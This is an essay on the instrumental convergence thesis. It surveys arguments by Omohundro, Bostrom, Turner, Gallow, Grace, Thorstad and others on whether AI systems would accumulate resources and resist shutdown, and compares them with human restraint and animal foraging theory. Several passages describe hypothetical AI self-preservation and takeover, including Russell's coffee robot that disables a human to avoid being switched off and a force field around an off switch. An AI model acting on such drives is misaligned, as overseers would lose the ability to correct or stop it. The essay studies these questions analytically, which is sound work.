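# What bounded human and animal goal pursuers show about instrumental resource accumulation

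## What the accumulation claim says and which agents could test it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents with very different aims would seek many of the same means. Money, energy, territory and computing power help with almost any project, and so does continuing to exist. Since the late 2000s, artificial intelligence (AI) theorists have used the thesis to argue that a powerful AI system might gather resources without limit and resist anyone who tried to switch it off, even if its designers had given it a harmless task. People, companies and foraging animals also pursue goals, some of them very well, but most of them stop gathering resources at some point. Knowing why they stop helps us judge how far the thesis holds for other kinds of agent.

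A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps the agent reach a final goal. If a woman saves for a boat because she loves sailing, sailing is her final goal and the savings are an instrumental one. Resource accumulation means acquiring and keeping resources, such as food, money, land, office or computers, beyond what the agent currently uses. Resistance to interruption is anything an agent does to keep others from stopping, replacing or removing it before it reaches its goal.

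### From a chess robot to a general thesis

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves and acquire resources. His running example, which he develops in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so the chess goal alone gives it a reason to prevent the unplugging, even though nobody built in a wish to survive. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, which it needs to search for moves, and money, which it could spend on chess books and tutors. Nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", by which he means tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

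The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), turned the example into a general thesis. Some instrumental goals, he wrote, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, and many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. (He disliked the word "drive". Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one keeps most people out of trouble that would get in the way of whatever else they want.)

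An agent that survives can usually do more to achieve a goal about the future. Bostrom argues that resources are useful because an agent with mature technology can turn matter and energy to nearly any purpose. It can use whatever its immediate task doesn't need for faster computing, backups and defences. He concludes that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligent agent without serious rivals to acquire resources without limit.

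The claim covers "a wide range" of goals, not all of them. In the draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources on the way would only delay the delivery.

### Three claims of different strength

Bostrom's statement moves from what would be useful to what agents will do. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), takes that step apart and names three claims:

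- Goal Realization: certain things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

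Thorstad uses his own attitude to money as an example. Money would help with many of his goals, so Goal Realization holds. He hopes for his salary every month, so Goal Pursuit holds to that extent. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, and he thinks most people find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing as well as unrealistic. He says this is because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and will not abandon these even for a large gain.

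Goal Pursuit can fail even when scruples play no part. Gallow writes that being a billionaire would serve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about how far an agent will go in seeking power. A nation-state can seek power without obliterating every competitor, since it may put at least a modest value on the lives of people elsewhere.

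These examples show that the inference can fail, but not how often it will. Thorstad's scruples come from wanting several things at once, whereas Omohundro's robot wants only chess. So the disagreement is largely about what else an agent would care about and what it would have to give up to accumulate resources. Hardly anyone disputes Goal Realization for money or energy, but it cannot settle either question.

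### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. The best-known result is from Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In their model, as Thorstad presents it, an agent moves among a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

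where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on the future, V*(s) is the most reward it could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E averages over the reward functions the agent might have. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at many possible goals. Turner and colleagues prove that if the futures open from one state include a relabelled copy of the futures open from another, the state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions, and that, under some conditions on the layout, moving towards it tends to be optimal. They establish "most" by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting the shuffles that favour each side. Suppose one door leads to a single resting place and another door to a choice of two. Rank the three places at random, and the best one lies behind the second door in four of the six rankings. Shutdown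 is the extreme case of the first door, a state that leads only to itself, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

Turner and colleagues' theorem is about staying switched on. For resources, they only conjecture that optimal policies which weigh the future heavily would tend to accumulate them at other agents' expense. The theorem also applies to optimal policies, and its model contains no training process that would make some reward functions more likely than others. Thorstad considers what happens if the shutdown state is replaced with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. By the same theorem, most reward functions now favour entering the network. One could answer that a sensible agent would see all those states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy with that answer, but accepting it means giving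 up the idea that the number of options predicts behaviour.

Gallow instead starts from desires, assuming for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's are drawn at random: each possible outcome gets a score, no outcome has a higher expected score than any other, and the scores are independent. Given any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more options, or with decisions that unfold over time, three biases appear. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or resources. In one of his cases, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to more choices, the agent is more likely to play than to take the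 safe option.

A bias towards a choice also does not guarantee it. Gallow notes that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say either. He thinks the bias towards keeping one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

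A commenter on Gallow's draft found a weak spot in his result. Even if any two complete plans are equally likely to be best, nearly all the best plans might begin with "improve technology", because better tools make every later step more effective. Gallow had said earlier in the exchange that being more numerous favors power-seeking plans and being less predictable counts against them, and that he had no idea which effect would be larger. The commenter therefore proposed a fully known, deterministic world in which better technology leaves the number of available actions unchanged, so that neither effect applies. This is a sketch rather than a proof, and the commenter granted that it depends a little on how the desires are drawn. Whether accumulation helps an agent depends on its environment and its desires, and the theorems take both as given.

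### Four ways to be bounded

A bounded agent here means one whose accumulation stops or slows. In economics and computer science, "bounded" often refers only to limited reasoning power. Four different causes can produce the same observable stop in accumulation.

The agent's wants may satiate, meaning that they fall towards zero as they are met. The clearest sign of satiation is that the agent does not take free resources, as a full diner turns down a free second dinner. A modest target does not guarantee satiation. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to recount them repeatedly, becoming slightly more certain each time, and it would continue for as long as it had nothing better to do. For such an agent to stop, its desire for certainty must also satiate.

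An agent may also stop accumulating resources because it is unable to get more. It would take more if it could reach them, hold them, or see how they were useful. Bostrom thinks agents become more likely to recognise useful means as they become more intelligent, so better tools and better reasoning should loosen this kind of limit.

Costs may also rise until the next unit is not worth acquiring. Two ideas from economics mostly explain when this happens: diminishing returns, where each further unit adds less than the one before, and opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative that the agent gives up by carrying on. Gallow's billionaire is one example. Thorstad's scruples are another, since robbery sacrifices something that a scrupulous person values. An agent with diminishing returns still has reason to continue while the next unit is worth more than it costs. Bostrom's superintelligence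 spends resources once on a space probe that copies itself, and after that even a small gain can justify further expansion. On his account, impatience would not limit its expansion either, because discounting the distant future reduces the present value of far-off resources and the present cost of fetching them by the same factor.

Gallow objects to the claim that a superintelligence would face low costs. A cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes low costs has already assumed something about the agent's desires. This is a good reply when the cost is a scruple or a dislike of effort, but it is weaker when the cost is energy or materials the agent could have used for its own goal, because Bostrom can then point to the physics of the probe.

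Finally, other agents may limit accumulation. Rivals may already hold the resource, its owners may defend it, or police may arrest whoever takes it. Omohundro observes that laws and their enforcement usually keep even human sociopaths from causing harm, and Bostrom allows that a latecomer might find that others already hold every accessible resource. Such checks often work by making it less worthwhile to take the resource, as a fine does, but they last only as long as the other agents have the power to impose them.

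Agents that stop accumulating for different reasons look alike from outside, so an observer has to change the agent's situation to tell the reasons apart. The observer can offer the resource free, ask less in exchange for it, improve the agent's tools, or remove its rivals, and see whether accumulation starts again. An agent that turns down a free and useful resource when nobody would punish it for taking it is a much better candidate for satiation than one that merely stops working for more.

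### Living agents as a test

People and animals can be tested this way. Researchers have measured their behavior carefully for a long time, and can compare the same animal hungry and fed, or the same worker at two wages. The thesis is about intelligent agents in general, and Bostrom himself uses human beings to work out its qualifications. Some critics of the AI argument go further and treat human restraint as a counterexample to it.

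The record can be misread as evidence for or against the accumulation claim. People usually seek far more than their biological minimum, and Bostrom attributes much of this to status, mates, friends and influence, with comfort and convenience as lesser motives. People want some of these things for their own sake. Many also place a final value on staying alive, so a man's fight for his life is weak evidence that his desire to survive follows from his other goals. Conversely, a citizen who takes only what is legally his may have modest wants, or he may fear prison.

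The sample is also small, and adding more species does little to fix that. Bostrom writes that all human minds form a "small and fairly tight cluster" among possible minds. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Gallow quotes, pictures a map of possible minds with humanity in a tiny circle, inside a somewhat larger but still tiny circle that holds all biological life. Animals share ancestors, and natural selection shaped them all. If a hundred related species all stop eating when full, they may have inherited the same mechanism from a common ancestor, so counting them as a hundred separate cases could overstate the evidence. Distant lineages that evolved the same limit independently would be stronger evidence, although selection still acted on both.

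A sample of humans and animals can show that a capable agent may be bounded and, where an experiment isolates the cause, what limits it. It cannot show what share of possible agents would stop accumulating. A limit caused by the time and energy needed to travel between two patches of food should appear in any agent that faces a similar constraint, but one caused by stomach size need not. Companies broaden the sample somewhat because they have no bodies and can outlive their founders, but people run them and courts restrain them.

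## The argument from human restraint, premise by premise

Critics who treat human restraint as a counterexample to the AI argument rely on four steps, though they seldom write all of them down:

- Capability: human beings are capable agents who plan and pursue goals.
- Restraint: almost no human being seeks unlimited resources or power.
- Insufficiency: so capable goal pursuit is not enough to make an agent accumulate without limit.
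- Resemblance: advanced AI systems would resemble human beings in whatever explains human restraint.

If all four hold, advanced AI systems would probably stop accumulating somewhere, as people do.

Capability and Restraint are easy to accept, with small reservations. People can plan decades ahead, and hardly anyone uses that ability to try to own everything. Some people have tried to conquer others, and humanity as a whole has taken over much of the planet without any one person aiming at it, so individuals show more restraint than the species does. Still, one capable agent that stops accumulating resources is enough to establish Insufficiency.

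But Insufficiency refutes only the claim that every capable goal pursuer accumulates without limit. Bostrom wrote about a wide range of goals and an agent without serious rivals, and Omohundro allowed that something could counteract his drives. Both positions are compatible with billions of people who seek only modest resources. Using human restraint as reassurance about AI also requires Resemblance, and most of the disagreement is about that premise.

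### Grace's romance and Thorstad's bank

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, gives the best-known version of the argument in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), where "x-risk" means existential risk, such as the risk of human extinction. Grace writes that she wants some good romance, and that she spends a lot of time on goals like this one and very little on trying to take over the universe. She thinks having the universe would help if getting it took no effort or resources, but it would take so much of both that the idea is laughable for almost any human goal. She accepts that an AI system might find a takeover easier than she would, but asks how much easier, since the plan has to go from laughable to obviously the best move. She calls this a quantitative empirical question.

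Her reasoning fits into a simple inequality. An agent does better by trying to take everything when

p × B > K + M

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, B is how much better success would serve the agent's goals than ordinary means would, K is the practical cost, including effort and punishment, and M is the loss of other things the agent cares about, such as the lives of people in the way. In the romance example p is close to zero and K is enormous. A much stronger agent would have a higher p and a lower K, so the example leaves open what even Grace would do with that much strength.

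In Thorstad's bank example, he would get away with the robbery, so p is high, K is low, and only his scruples (M) hold him back. He writes that to show that AI systems would be catastrophic, one must show that they would be so unconcerned with the consequences that they would accept disempowering humanity to achieve their goals.

Thorstad also defends Resemblance directly. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her. If his options also included blackmail and murder, most ways of shuffling his values among them would lead him to commit a crime. Yet he does not think he could easily have had those values, however many crimes are added to his options. He argues that an AI system able to learn values, and trained in reasonably well-chosen environments, would be in a similar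 position. Its moral learning could be far from perfect and it would still conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity.

He supports this with a small test. He asked GPT-4o, a language model, to suppose that it was superintelligent and had the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model can produce the right reasons, but it is weak evidence about how a system would act over a long task. The writer Jason Crawford (2023) sets aside questionnaires in which language models express a wish for wealth or survival, because the models learned from human text and their answers don't show that they would plan to get these things. The same caution applies to GPT-4o's refusal.

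In Crawford's version of the argument from human restraint, people who act on behalf of others often misbehave, but they do it by taking bribes, over-billing clients, prescribing unnecessary procedures or faking data. He sees little basis for expecting AI misbehavior to go as far as world conquest. But limited opportunity could also explain these examples. Lawyers can over-bill because clients find it hard to check the hours, but they have no way to take over the world. An agent whose only limits were p and K would behave in much the same way.

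### People as pseudo-agents

Grace also doubts that AI systems would pursue their goals thoroughly enough to be dangerous. She defines a utility maximizer as an agent that always does whatever it expects to score highest on one fixed measure of value. She agrees that many such agents would want to control everything, though not those that are easily satisfied or care only about the near future. But always finding the highest-scoring action takes more computation than any physical system can do. She therefore calls all real goal pursuers, including people, "pseudo-agents", which push towards goals without taking every effective opportunity.

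She pictures something like a spectrum, with a thermostat at one end, a system that also controls the windows further along, and one that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees towards the far end. "Weak pseudo-agents" make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to reach it. Her example is a machine built from a huge number of if-then rules, which might tidy a house reliably without ever searching for ways to become better at it. She thinks buyers may prefer such systems if thorough maximizers are hard to control, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways.

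This is a reason for hope about AI, but it weakens the argument from human restraint. If people stop accumulating because they pursue their goals patchily, then Capability is less true than it looked, and a more consistent agent might carry on. Grace herself takes little comfort from the human case. People, she writes, seem "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming." Her hope rests on systems that are less like agents than we are, which is a different hope from Thorstad's. (She also runs the AI argument on corporations, to show that it proves too much.)

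### Jenner and Treutlein's reply

Seven weeks later, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein published a point-by-point answer, *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (2022). Their argument does not rely on utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably brings about some objective, and they argue that the danger depends on how difficult the objective is. They agree that a system could drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But a system that reliably achieves something all of humanity currently can't, such as preventing all disease, must almost by definition find methods that nobody has found, and they expect most of those methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition makes objectives harder to achieve. For example, an AI system that places advertisements well enough to win an election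 may no longer be good enough once the other party has one too.

They answer the romance example indirectly, by claiming that people will keep building more capable systems until some can take over the world, not that a slightly superhuman system could. In the inequality, this means that p rises and K falls until an attempt is worthwhile. They also don't think short-term goals would prevent a takeover, because if it needs less than a year, it can serve a goal that is only a few years away.

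The reply works against any version of Resemblance that relies on weakness, although p depends on relative strength and need not rise if people and their other AI systems get better at stopping takeovers just as quickly. It works less well against Thorstad. Even if most routes to a hard objective involve grabbing resources, a system doesn't choose its route at random, and Jenner and Treutlein themselves think that safe routes exist. They worry that nobody yet knows how to build a system that reliably takes them when the objective is hard enough, and they cite the unintended side effects that training already produces. They also think that any objective ambitious enough to make the world permanently safe from AI would be hard enough to be dangerous, but they admit that this rests on "fuzzy intuitions."

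### The 2019 debate: human ambition as the evidence

Other critics had already used human behavior in the opposite way, by trying to explain why people seek power at all. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, put it down to evolution. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain status and offspring, so we tend to confuse it with the drive to dominate. They point out that female Asian elephants are intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either, although males of both species fight over mates. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so Zador and LeCun see no reason for them to have a survival instinct or the urge to dominate that comes with it. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry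 and Friederich attribute this argument to optimists about AI.

A critic who combines the evolutionary argument with the one from human restraint has to explain why AI would lack the cause of our ambition but have the cause of our restraint, when natural selection may well have produced both. The evolutionary argument is also incomplete on its own, because the fact that evolution gave animals a survival instinct doesn't show that nothing else could produce self-protective behavior.

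The computer scientist Stuart Russell described another way it could arise, in a Facebook exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his toy decision problem, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off first, but the robot can press a button that disables the human. With a probability q of being switched off and a penalty of k coffees for pressing the button, the robot's expected reward is 1 − q coffees if it leaves the button alone and 1 − k if it presses, so it presses whenever q is greater than k. Russell's problem has no penalty for pressing, so the robot presses if there is any chance of being switched off.

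Zador replied that people would retaliate against a real robot or build other robots to protect themselves. Russell answered that this changed the problem he had set. Russell's robot, like Omohundro's chess player, does have a reason to protect itself, but Zador showed that the reason may be too weak to act on. The threat of retaliation shrinks, however, as the robot grows stronger. Zador added that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing anyone, and Russell counted that as another outcome to avoid.

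LeCun argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee would have no reason to protect itself after delivering it, and that only very foolish designers would leave safeguards out of its objective. He also thought instrumental goals were much weaker drives than built-in ones, since otherwise orangutans would try to dominate. The comparison is hard to interpret because orangutans are solitary and may gain little from ruling others, or may be unable to plan for it. We can't infer from either explanation what a more capable agent would do if dominance served its goals.

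LeCun attributed human good behavior to education, the desire for social acceptance, and laws that deter people from stealing through fear of punishment. The threat of punishment would not restrain an agent that could ignore the police. LeCun answered that designers can write limits directly into a machine's objective, which they can't do with people. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who moderated much of the exchange, was less sure. He wrote that badly chosen objectives did limited and local damage when the agents were individual humans, but that more powerful agents can exploit the flaws more easily and do more harm. He still thought it reasonable to expect that people would learn to handle the problem. By July 2024 he was more worried. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio (2024) described a race towards entities smarter than humans, with goals of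 their own and no reliable way to make those goals compatible with ours.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

People in these disputes explain an agent's restraint differently, and each explanation corresponds to a part of the inequality. Competing values make M large. Limited capability makes p small or K large. Fear of punishment counts as limited capability, because a strong enough agent could escape punishment. Satiation brings B close to zero.

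Whether AI systems would resemble people in this respect depends on why people hold back. If people hold back because they are weak, a much more powerful AI system would not share that limit. If they hold back because of their values, the resemblance depends on whether training gives AI systems comparable values. If they hold back because their wants can be satisfied, it depends on whether an AI system's goals can be satisfied in the same way.

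The explanations also make different predictions about what happens when an agent's circumstances change:

| Why the agent holds back | It becomes richer | It becomes stronger | Others watch it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing values | It may gather more, but still refuses gains that harm what it values | It leaves alone what it could now seize | Little changes |
| Limited capability | It keeps gathering, and faster if wealth is useful for getting more | It takes more as its strength grows | It takes more |
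| Satiation | It gathers less and may turn down free resources | It reaches its fill sooner, then stops | Little changes once it has enough |

Reducing oversight helps distinguish limited capability from competing values and satiation. Offering a free resource that harms nobody to take then distinguishes competing values from satiation, because a scrupulous agent that wants more will accept it. More than one explanation will often apply to the same person, who may have enough food, want more money and refuse to steal it.

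Everyday choices are a poor test of whether people seek power, because it is often unclear which choice would bring more of it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds a similar problem in the theory. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim may predict little because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. An option to take everything would clearly rank highest, but almost nobody has ever had that option.

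### How much restraint proves

A small calculation shows why this matters. Consider two hypotheses about a typical person. On the first, her values or her satiation would hold her back even if taking everything would pay. On the second, only weakness holds her back. Start by giving each a probability of one half, and suppose we observe that she never tries to take everything. At human strength the attempt would almost never pay, so we would expect to see this either way. Say its probability is 0.99 if her wants hold her back and 0.95 if only weakness does. (All the numbers here are illustrative.) Bayes' rule then gives

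P(wants | restraint) = (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.51

A lifetime of restraint has moved us from 50% to 51%.

Observing billions of restrained people adds little to observing one. Most of the gap between 0.95 and 1 reflects our doubt about a single fact that applies to everyone, namely whether someone with human strength could gain by taking everything. If no one could, the hundredth person would hold back for the same reason as the first, whichever hypothesis is true. Multiplying the ratio 0.99/0.95 across just a hundred people would make the odds about 62 to 1 in favour of wants, but this overstates the evidence because it treats each person's restraint as independent.

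Now suppose the same woman manages a fund that nobody audits and could quietly take a large sum. If her wants would restrain her, the chance that she leaves the money alone might be 0.9. If only fear of failure or punishment restrains her, it might be 0.1. The probability that her wants explain her restraint rises from 50% to 90% if she leaves the money alone, and falls to 10% if she takes it.

Grace's romance example resembles the first calculation, since she stipulates that taking over the universe would require far too much effort. Thorstad's bank example resembles the second, since he stipulates that he would get away with the robbery. But he is predicting his own behavior, not describing a real opportunity he turned down. Real cases of people handling unwatched money would be better evidence, though someone who doesn't steal from a fund might still be tempted to take control of a country.

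## When a forager stops: the marginal value theorem

Ecologists who study feeding animals can set the size of a reward and how hard it is to reach, and watch the same animal choose hundreds of times. Much of this work concerns patch foraging, in which food lies in separate clumps, or patches, with nothing to eat in between. A bird finds berries more and more slowly as it strips a bush, and at some point it flies off, usually with berries still on the branches. The standard theory of patch foraging explains why the bird leaves without assuming that it has become less hungry.

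### Charnov's rule

The ecologist Eric Charnov published the marginal value theorem in 1976. According to the theorem, a forager should leave a patch when its rate of gain there has fallen to the average rate for the whole habitat, counting travel time between patches.

Calcagno, Mailleret and colleagues (2013), in *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes*, give the formal version. Suppose that all patches are alike, that the trip from one to the next takes T minutes, and that a forager gains g(t) units of food by staying t minutes. Each round of travelling and feeding takes T + t minutes, so the forager's long-run rate of gain is

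R(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

The best stay is the value of t that makes R as large as possible. Setting the derivative of R to zero gives

g′(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

The left side, g′(t), is the rate at which the forager is gaining food at that moment, and the right side, R, is its long-run average rate across both travelling and feeding. The forager should stay as long as g′(t) is larger than R, because another minute in the patch then brings in more food than an average minute of travelling and feeding. R is therefore the amount of food the forager gives up, on average, for each minute it stays in the patch.

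The rule requires diminishing returns, because a forager whose patch never ran down would have no reason to leave. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) lists this assumption along with the assumption that the forager already knows how good the patches are and how often it will meet them. The theorem also leaves out predators and competitors.

### A worked example

Let g(t) = 100t / (4 + t). The forager gets 50 units in the first 4 minutes, and its total creeps towards 100 without ever reaching it. Dividing by T + t and rearranging gives

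R(t) = 100 / (t + 4T/t + 4 + T)

This is largest when t + 4T/t is smallest, which happens when t is the square root of 4T.

| Travel time | Best stay | Food taken from each patch | Food left behind | Long-run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 minutes | 33 units | 67 units | 11.1 a minute |
| 9 minutes | 6 minutes | 60 units | 40 units | 4 a minute |
| 25 minutes | 10 minutes | 71 units | 29 units | 2.0 a minute |

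The forager that takes the least from each patch gathers food the fastest. It leaves two thirds of the food in each patch because a fresh one is only a minute away. Someone watching a single patch would think this forager more restrained than the one that travels 25 minutes between patches, even though the first forager gathers more than five times as much food per minute.

If the food in every patch doubles, both sides of Charnov's equation double, so with 9 minutes of travel the best stay is still 6 minutes, and the forager takes 120 units instead of 60. An animal that left because it was full would leave sooner. But Calcagno and colleagues prove that the forager should leave a patch earlier if only the other patches improve, even though neither that patch nor the forager's appetite has changed.

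Where patches differ, the forager should leave each one when its intake falls to the same rate, the habitat average. If that average is 4 units a minute, the forager should spend about 3 minutes in a patch half as rich as the one in the example and about 10 minutes in a patch twice as rich. It should skip any patch that starts below 4 units a minute, even if it is hungry and the food is freely available.

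### Tests on birds, monkeys and people

Cowie (1977) ran an early test of the theorem on great tits in an aviary. He gave hungry birds several patches of equal quality and varied the time and effort needed to travel between them. The birds stayed longer in a patch when travel took longer, as the theorem predicts, but their stays varied a good deal and were more often too long than too short.

This turned out to be typical. Nonacs (2001), in *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem*, surveyed 26 studies that compared how long animals stayed with the theorem's numerical predictions. The animals missed the prediction in 23 of them. They mostly stayed too long in 19 studies, mostly left too early in two, and erred about equally in both directions in the other two. In seven further studies the behavior didn't fit the theorem either, but he could not tell in which direction. If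 the 21 studies with a clear direction had been coin tosses, 19 or more would have landed on "too long" about once in 9,000 tries. Random error is therefore a poor explanation, although this figure exaggerates the strength of the evidence a little, since some of the same researchers appear more than once with the same species, and Nonacs did not check the original calculations.

The size of the errors varied widely. Bluegill sunfish stayed 4% to 157% too long on average, depending on conditions, while 11 of 12 starlings in an experiment by Cuthill and colleagues (1994) matched the prediction. Some later papers call the theorem a good description of foraging, as *Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* does for "humans, monkeys, seals, and even plants". That description is well supported for the direction in which behavior shifts, but less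 so for exactly how long a forager stays in a patch.

Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2011) looked for the comparison in the brain by recording single neurons in macaques during a simulated patch-leaving task. The neurons were in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. According to *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience*, they fired faster the longer a monkey stayed in a patch, and the monkey left when the firing reached a threshold. On trials where firing rose quickly, the monkey left early. When the trip to the next patch was longer, firing rose more slowly and the threshold was higher. *Revisiting foraging approaches in neuroscience* interprets this as a possible threshold for switching that accounts for the time needed to switch. The recordings don't show that these neurons cause the monkey to leave, but the effect of trip length suggests that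 they track more than how much the monkey has already eaten or drunk.

Constantino and Daw (2015) turned the problem into a computer game in which people pick apples. *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards* describes a later version, in which the player sees a tree and either harvests it or leaves for a new one. The apples are converted to money at the end. Each harvest brings 88% or 94% as many apples as the one before, depending on the orchard, and travel takes 6 or 12 seconds. Players spend six and a half minutes in each orchard, so a slow decision leaves them less time to pick apples elsewhere.

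*Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* writes Charnov's rule for such an orchard as: leave when

κ × r < ρ × h

where r is the last harvest, κ is the fraction that remains for the next one, ρ is the average number of apples per second in that orchard and h is the time one harvest takes. Suppose that the last harvest brought 7 apples, κ is 0.88, the average is 2 apples a second and a harvest takes 3 seconds. The next harvest should bring about 6.2 apples, slightly more than the 6 that three seconds bring on average, so the player should stay. The harvest after that should bring only 5.4, so the player should then leave. People also tend to "overharvest" in tasks of this kind, which means that they stay after the rule would have them go.

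### Why foragers stay too long

Overstaying reduces how much food a forager gets, even though it might look like greed. In the worked example with 9 minutes of travel, a forager that stays 10 minutes instead of 6 takes more from each patch but averages 3.8 units a minute instead of 4. Overstaying has several possible explanations, and more than one could be true.

One explanation for staying too long is that foragers can't time their departures exactly and lose less by leaving late than by leaving early. In the same example, staying 4 minutes too long reduces the forager's intake by 6%, while leaving 4 minutes too early reduces it by 24%. A forager with poor timing therefore does well to aim a little late. Departure times do vary a lot. *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, a 2026 reanalysis of two human datasets and one rat dataset, attributes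 this variability to randomness in the choices themselves.

Another explanation is that foragers have to learn how good the habitat is. If a forager in the example believes that travel takes 25 minutes when it takes 9, it will stay 10 minutes, which is the right choice given its estimate. Harhen and Bornstein (2023) defend such an account for people, in which overharvesting reflects rational learning about what kinds of patch there are and planning that adapts to what the person has learned. Using simulations, Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026) found in *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* that running down a patch helps a forager learn rates faster, but not what the habitat is made up of.

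The animal evidence for learning is mixed. Among the studies Nonacs surveyed, Hubbard and Cook (1978) found that parasitoid wasps spent too long in poor patches but did so less as they gained experience. Cuthill and colleagues (1990) found that starlings stayed longer after a long trip than after a short one. A fully informed bird would ignore the length of its last trip, so the starlings may still have been estimating the average. But Kamil and colleagues (1993) found that feeding blue jays beforehand made them stay even longer in empty patches. Nonacs takes this as a sign that the jays were not underestimating their environment.

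Impatience could also keep an animal in place, because the current patch provides food right away while a new patch provides it only after a trip. In *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, Kane and colleagues tested rats in a foraging task and then gave them choices between a small reward soon and a larger one later. The rats chose the larger reward more often as its size increased and less often as the wait grew longer. An impatient animal would like more food but gets less because it gives too little weight to food that comes later.

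None of these explanations depends on the forager being a living thing. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes a software agent that learned by trial and error to collect apples, using a learned model of its surroundings to predict what would happen next. Its behavior came close to Charnov's rule, but it also stayed longer than the rule prescribes. The paper suggests that incomplete information may be partly responsible, since the agent saw only part of its environment. The apples could also grow back, partly at random, which the theorem doesn't allow for. Still, this is some evidence that both the rule and the typical departure from it come from the problem the forager faces, and so might appear in artificial agents as well as animals.

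Sometimes an animal never travels to another patch. In *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026) kept pigeons hungry, at 85–90% of their normal weight, and hid 30 peas on each of two platforms. When one platform was on the ground and the other 75 centimetres up, four of the nine birds in the analysis had visited the raised platform by the end of the first session, and six by the end of the fourth. A bird that stayed below missed half the food. Perhaps the flight wasn't worth the effort, or perhaps the birds didn't realise there was food up there, a possibility the researchers had foreseen when they planned the order of the sessions. In the second case, the birds were limited by their ability to recognise a resource within easy reach.

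### Danger and missed opportunities

Charnov's forager has nothing to do except eat. Real animals also watch for predators, look for mates and feed their young, and Joel Brown (1988) found a way to include these in the stopping point. His measure is the giving-up density, the density of food that remains in a patch when the forager leaves. In his model, as Nonacs presents it, the forager should leave when its harvest rate H has fallen to

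H = C + P + MOC

where C is the energy cost of foraging, P is the amount of food that would just compensate for the risk of being eaten, and MOC is the missed opportunity cost, for example of not looking for a mate. All of them are in units of food per minute.

Suppose, using the gain curve from the worked example, that foraging uses up 0.5 units a minute and missed opportunities amount to another 0.5. Under a bush, where no owl can strike, P is zero and the animal should stay until its harvest rate falls to 1 unit a minute, which leaves 20 units of food. In the open, with P at 3, it should leave when the rate falls to 4, with 40 units still there. The extra 20 units measure how much the animal minds the danger. Brown tested the model on kangaroo rats, and he and two colleagues later tested it on fox squirrels. As predicted, the animals made less use of a patch when the risk of predation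 or the missed opportunities increased.

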